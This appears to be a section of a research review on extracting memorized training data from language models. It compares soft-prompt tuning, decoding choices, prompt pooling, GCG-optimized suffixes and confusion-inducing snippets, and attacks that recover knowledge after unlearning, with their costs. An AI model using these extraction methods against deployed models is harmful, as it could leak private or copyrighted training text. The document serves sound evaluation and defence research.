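Researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on the test questions until it had memorized them, optimized a prompt on that model with seven examples, and gave the prompt to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The researchers attribute the gain to knowledge that the prompt injected. But the original model may equally have had that knowledge already and used it poorly, since the prompt could have made it better at choosing among the lettered answers.

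In further support of this reading, Feng and colleagues found that an unlearned model given an optimized prompt scored 53.9% when they graded the letter it chose, but only 26.3% when they judged its open-ended answers. Random guessing among four options would score 25%. High scores on multiple-choice tests are therefore poor evidence that a model can reproduce the forgotten information. They recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information an attack could supply, and test several answer formats.

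*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) added Hindi filler to biology questions, and a model unlearned with a method called ELM then answered 57.3% correctly. The filler was irrelevant to the questions and couldn't have supplied the answers, so the model must have kept much of the knowledge. For another method, RMU, classifiers trained on the model's hidden vectors found no meaningful information left. Whether recovered answers show retained knowledge can therefore depend on the unlearning method as well as the attack.

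Work from 2026 does not consistently distinguish information stored in the model from information supplied by the prompt. *REBEL* (2026) evolves text prompts through repeated queries, and assumes that no prompt should reliably extract an answer from a model that has truly forgotten it. This assumption fails for any prompt that includes the answer. *POPS* (2026) attacks models that process both images and text, and reports 82% recovery with its optimized suffixes, compared with 48% for GCG. A higher recovery rate means a stronger attack, but it doesn't show whether the information came from the model or the prompt.

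### Deduplication and private training

Developers can also reduce memorization before or during training. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same web text with and without duplicates. Removing near-duplicate documents or repeated 50-token strings reduced memorization, but any practical definition of a duplicate misses some duplicates. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile memorized a smaller share of their data. These models trained on that data one and a half times, which may have offset some of the benefit.

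Both studies used plain prefixes. No one appears to have published a test of deduplication or differentially private training against optimized prompts. A first test of deduplication would be easy because the Pythia models trained with and without it are both public. Researchers could train a shared prompt on each version and compare the gains in extraction. The licenses in the GPT-Neo benchmark would be a hard case for deduplication, since many copies differ just enough that a simple filter would miss them.

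The guarantee of differentially private training applies to the finished weights, so it also covers anything an attacker computes from them, including a shared soft prompt, as long as the attacker doesn't already have the protected record. It doesn't prevent someone who has a text from encoding it in a prompt optimized for that text. Carlini and colleagues note that private training can take longer and usually makes the model less useful. Lukas and colleagues measured low leakage after private training, but they used ordinary prompts, so how much an optimized prompt would add is unknown.

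## How much optimization adds to plain prompting

GPT-Neo 1.3B with a 50-token prefix is the only setting that enough teams have attacked to compare results across studies. In that setting, *CoSPED* reports an extraction rate 20.2 points higher than greedy decoding from the plain prefix. The method behind the higher rate uses both better decoding and a learned prompt, and the two rates were probably measured on different test passages.

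### Separating decoding from tuning

| Attack | Learned prompt | Decoding | Exact-match rate | Test prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdayi and colleagues | None | Greedy | 45.0% | 1,000, redrawn five times |
| Yu and colleagues | None | Beam search, 5 beams | 51.3% | A different 1,000 |
| *Ethicist* | None | 100 samples, lowest perplexity | 51.3% | One random 1,000 |
| Ozdayi and colleagues | 100 vectors | Greedy | 54.3% | Same as their plain run |
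| *Ethicist* | 100 vectors | Greedy | 58.7% | Same as its plain run |
| *Ethicist* | 100 vectors | 100 samples, lowest perplexity | 62.3% | Same as its plain run |
| *Ethicist* | 100 vectors | Beam search, 10 beams | 64.5% | Same as its plain run |
| *CoSPED* | 100 vectors | Token-diversity rule | 65.2% | From the same 15,000 passages |

Beam search adds 6.3 percentage points over greedy decoding without a learned prompt (45.0% to 51.3%) and 5.8 points with one (58.7% to 64.5%). The learned prompt adds 13.7 points under greedy decoding and 13.2 under beam search. Together, the learned prompt and beam search add 19.5 points over plain greedy decoding.

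The combined gain is almost exactly the sum of the two separate gains. The gains from the decoding changes that Yu and colleagues combined did not add up this way. The difference is probably because a learned prompt changes which suffix is most probable.

The 13-point figure is probably too high, because it compares rates from different test passages. When Ozdayi and colleagues redrew their test set five times, the extraction rate with plain prompting had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what chance predicts for 1,000 passages. Two equally good attacks tested on different draws could therefore differ by up to about 4 points.

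Comparisons on the same passages show smaller gains. Ozdayi and colleagues report a gain of 9.3 points with greedy decoding. *Ethicist* reports 11.0 points when sampling and ranking are held the same, or 9.5 without its smoothing loss. The best available estimate is therefore that a shared prompt adds 9 to 11 points on this benchmark.

*CoSPED*'s plain-prompting baselines also match figures in the two earlier papers to the decimal, so its leads of 20.2 and 13.9 points over plain prompting probably come from comparing results on different test sets.

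Al Sahili and colleagues provide the most precise extraction rate for plain prompting. With 20 samples per prefix, they recovered 49.0% of the suffixes across all 15,000 passages, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. A single tuned prompt can't be tested on all the passages because it is trained on most of them. Fifteen prompts would cover them all if each were tested on a different thousand passages left out of its training.

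### Whether tuning reaches new text

A prompt could raise the exact-match rate either by making the model produce suffixes it would otherwise almost never generate, or by moving the true suffix to the top of a mostly unchanged set of candidates. Candidate coverage helps distinguish these two effects.

| | Al-Kaswan and colleagues | *Ethicist* |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | None | 100 vectors |
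| Candidates per prefix | 100 | 100 |
| True suffix among the candidates | 66.9% | 69% |
| True suffix chosen | 49.8% | 63% |
| True suffix generated but not chosen | 17.1% | 6% |

The two attacks differ far more in how often they choose the true suffix than in how often they generate it, which suggests that the gap comes mainly from the order in which they rank candidate suffixes.

The other results fit this pattern. Greedy decoding from the plain prefix finds 45.0% of the suffixes, and taking 100 samples raises that to 66.9%. Each gain from tuning is smaller than this difference of about 22 percentage points. All the tuned rates in the first table are below 66.9%, and so is the 65.1% that Wang and colleagues reached by computing a separate prompt from each prefix. The attacks could have reached these rates without finding any suffix that repeated plain sampling would have missed.

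When the model gives a slightly different license text a higher probability than the target, drawing more samples with a plain prompt only confirms this. An optimized prompt can shift the probabilities so that the target becomes the more likely text.

The two studies sampled differently, which weakens the case for reordering. Al-Kaswan and colleagues seem to have drawn from the four most probable tokens at each step. *Ethicist* used top-p sampling at 0.7, which often leaves only one token to choose from, so its candidates vary less. A plain prefix sampled that way might cover well under 66.9% of the suffixes, which would mean that tuning also raised coverage. The tuned prompt might cover more than 69% if more tokens were allowed at each step.

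An experiment on one set of test prefixes could settle this. It would generate 100 candidates for each prefix with the learned prompt and 100 without it, then rank each set twice, using the model's probabilities with and without the prompt:

| Source of the candidates | Ranked without the prompt | Ranked with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prefix | 51.3% | Not measured |
| Learned prompt and prefix | Not measured | 62.3% |

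The top right cell matters most. A result near 62% would mean the prompt works mainly by reordering candidates that the plain prefix already produces. A result near 51% would mean the prompt has to be present during generation. The experiment should use a wide sampler as well as top-p, since a narrow sampler might discard the true suffix before ranking.

A second test computes the probability the model assigns to each true suffix with and without the optimized prompt, which takes two passes per passage and no sampling. A suffix whose probability rises from 0.001% to 10% would count as newly reachable, while a rise from 20% to 60% would count as reordering outputs that were already reachable.

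If a tuned prompt only reorders candidates, it would mainly help attackers who can't check their guesses. They have to trust the top candidate, so they would gain the full 9 to 11 points. An attacker who can check guesses would gain little, because the correct text only has to appear somewhere among the candidates.

### More of the passage or a longer prompt

*CoSPED* varied both the length of the soft prompt and the length of the prefix. These are its exact-match rates on GPT-Neo 1.3B:

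| Soft prompt | 50-token prefix | 100-token prefix | 150-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vectors | 55.7% | 79.5% | 94.8% |
| 100 vectors | 64.5% | 80.8% | 95.1% |
| 150 vectors | 62.1% | 80.6% | 93.9% |

With a 20-vector soft prompt and a 50-token prefix, doubling the prefix adds 23.8 points, while lengthening the soft prompt to 100 vectors adds 8.8. The 80 extra vectors add only 1.3 points with a 100-token prefix and 0.3 with a 150-token prefix.

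This comparison leaves out what the first 20 vectors contribute. The full 100 vectors add about 13 points to plain sampling's 51.3%, which is still little more than half the gain from 50 more tokens of the passage. Real context helps more because it is specific to the target and can reveal, for example, which program a license belongs to.

*Ethicist* tested prefixes of 10 to 50 tokens and found that the exact-match rate rose almost linearly with prefix length. The slope was similar with and without the learned prompt, so the prompt's advantage seems roughly constant over this range.

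In practice, using a longer prefix and training a prompt are rarely alternatives. A publisher checking for its own article has the whole text, so it should try a long prefix before training a prompt. An attacker who has only 50 tokens of a passage can't lengthen the prefix but can still train a prompt.

The rates near 95% partly reflect how the benchmark was built. Google Research chose only passages that the model can reproduce at some prefix length, and it supplied 100 tokens of earlier text for each 50-token prefix. When the prefix includes all 150 tokens, extraction can fail only if the passage needs more context, a shorter prefix works better, or the soft prompt interferes.

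If Google Research found its passages by giving GPT-Neo 1.3B the same 150 tokens, the plain prefix would already recover nearly all of them, and a soft prompt that recovered 95% would make extraction slightly worse. *CoSPED*'s table has no row without a soft prompt, so it doesn't rule this out.

Ordinary training text is much harder to extract. The research group SAFR AI attacked Pythia and Llama models and reports in *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* that the probability of the true suffix stayed "exceedingly low" for pretraining text, even after a 50-token prefix. A prompt that helps with recall can do little when the probability is that low. On StarCoderBase, where plain prefixes recovered less than 10% of the suffixes, Wang and colleagues gained only about one percentage point from a shared prompt.

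### Varying the prompt and the model without optimizing either

An attacker can also try many ordinary prompts and pool the results. In December 2025, More, Ganesh and Farnadi, in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, measured how much this adds. Their attacker sees the model's outputs and probabilities but has no gradients. It counts a suffix as extracted if any model $G_i$ in a set produces the suffix $x$ from any modified version $F_j$ of the prefix $p$:

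$$\max_{i,\,j}\ \mathbb{1}\left[\,G_i(F_j(p)) = x\,\right]$$

The 100,000 sequences came from a uniform sample of Pythia's training data, so they were not preselected for being easy to extract. The standard attack gave Pythia 6.9B a 50-token prefix and required it to produce the next 50 tokens.

| What the attacker varies | Gain in extracted text |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Over 20% |
| The training checkpoint | Up to 1.5 times as much |
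| Two of prompt length, model size and checkpoint | 2 to 3 times as much as a single setup |

Longer prefixes extract more on average, but combining results from several lengths yielded more than a 500-token prefix alone, so some passages were extracted only when the prompt included less of the preceding text. Masking or deleting random tokens sharply reduced the extraction rate, but the altered prompts still extracted a few suffixes that the intact prompts did not. Smaller models and earlier checkpoints also produced some passages that larger or later ones did not.

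Varying the prompt gives about the same relative gain as using a soft prompt, which raised Ozdayi and colleagues' extraction rate by 9.3 points, or 21% of the rate with plain prompting. But their attack returns one suffix per prefix, while More and colleagues count the best of many outputs. More and colleagues' attacker recognizes a success by comparing outputs with the true text, which the attacker already has. This suits an audit, but someone trying to learn an unknown suffix would still have to work out which output is correct.

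Pooling can raise the total but never lower it, and the same is true of repeated sampling from one unchanged prompt. More and colleagues don't compare their variations with an equal number of ordinary samples, so it is unclear how much the variety contributes. If the two- to threefold gain is measured from the setup that needs the least compute in that experiment, Pythia 1.4B with a 100-token prefix, part of it also comes from the known benefit of larger models and longer prefixes.

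Pooling checkpoints also raised the extraction rate for personal details, from 22.16% for the best single setup to 33.07%. The increase persisted in Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, although deduplication lowered the rates overall.

More and colleagues also asked how an attacker should use a limited compute budget. They assumed that the compute per query grows in proportion to model size and with the square of the prefix length. One 200-token query then uses as much compute as four 100-token queries, which could go to four different checkpoints. With the same budget, the best mix of less compute-intensive setups always extracted more than the strongest single setup that fit the budget.

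### Optimizing a prompt without any training data

The soft prompts above all learn from known training passages. The confusion-inducing attacks in *Retracing the Past* (2025) need none. They use GCG, the search that swaps real tokens, to find a snippet that leaves the model as uncertain as possible about each next token. If $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at position $t$ of a snippet $S$ with $L$ tokens, the search looks for

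$$S^* = \arg\max_S \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t$$

The idea came from attacks that ask a model to repeat a word forever. When Llama 2 70B stopped repeating the word and reproduced training text, its uncertainty had risen sharply just beforehand.

The test generated text from 500 prompts for each attack and counted how many outputs contained a 50-token string that also appears in open web collections:

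| Model | Five words or so from Wikipedia | Random tokens | Optimized tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 7.0% | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.6% | 10.8% | 22.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.4% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The 22.2% isn't comparable with the rates for GPT-Neo. It is the share of outputs that contain a match with any document, whereas the benchmark requires one chosen suffix immediately after its prefix. An output could run to 512 tokens, which gives up to 463 overlapping chances to match. The model is also more than 50 times larger than GPT-Neo 1.3B. Meta has not disclosed Llama's training data, so some matches may be with documents that the model never saw in that form, and some memorized text may have gone uncounted.

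Optimization roughly doubled the number of outputs with a match on Llama 2 70B, from 54 to 111, but made no difference on the chat version. Fine-tuning the chat version on questions paired with wrong answers raised the match rate to 3.0% with optimized tokens and 2.4% with random ones, a difference of three outputs.

The concern that a prompt itself encodes the extracted text doesn't apply to these snippets. The search that produces them uses no target passage and rewards only uncertainty, so it can't encode a particular document in the snippet. However, the attacker can't choose which text the model outputs.

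### What the gains cost

| Attack | Known training passages | Reported computation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues, generation only | None | About 1 hour on an RTX 3080 for 1,000 prefixes | Output probabilities |
| Ozdayi and colleagues | 14,000 | About 54 minutes on eight GPUs | Weights |
| *Ethicist* | 14,000, including 1,400 for validation | Under 20 hours on one V100 | Weights |
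| *CoSPED* | Most of the same 15,000 | 30 passes through the data on three RTX 3090s | Weights |
| More and colleagues | The true text of each target | One query per prompt and model | Outputs and probabilities |
| *Retracing the Past* | None | Up to 51,200 candidate snippets per search, on H100s | Weights |

Computation is the smallest obstacle. *Ethicist*'s gain of 11.0 points means that it extracts 110 more suffixes per 1,000 prefixes, using less than 11 minutes of GPU time for each additional suffix. The attacker trains the prompt once and can then apply it to any number of prefixes, so the GPU time per additional suffix falls with use.

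The training passages are harder to obtain, and the benchmark supplied thousands that Google Research had already filtered for memorization. Without such a list, an attacker would collect mostly passages that the model can't reproduce, and these would probably be less useful for training the prompt. Neither Ozdayi and colleagues nor *Ethicist* reports how the gain changes with fewer passages or with unfiltered ones.

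The attack requires both the model's weights and passages from its training data, which also limits when it is useful. For GPT-Neo, someone with access to the training data can look up the suffix directly, and Google Research had to ask contestants not to search the Pile for their test prefixes. A learned prompt would be more useful against a model with public weights and partly secret training data, such as Llama, where public pages could serve as training passages and the secret part as the target. The shared-prompt experiments on long passages all used models whose training data is public.
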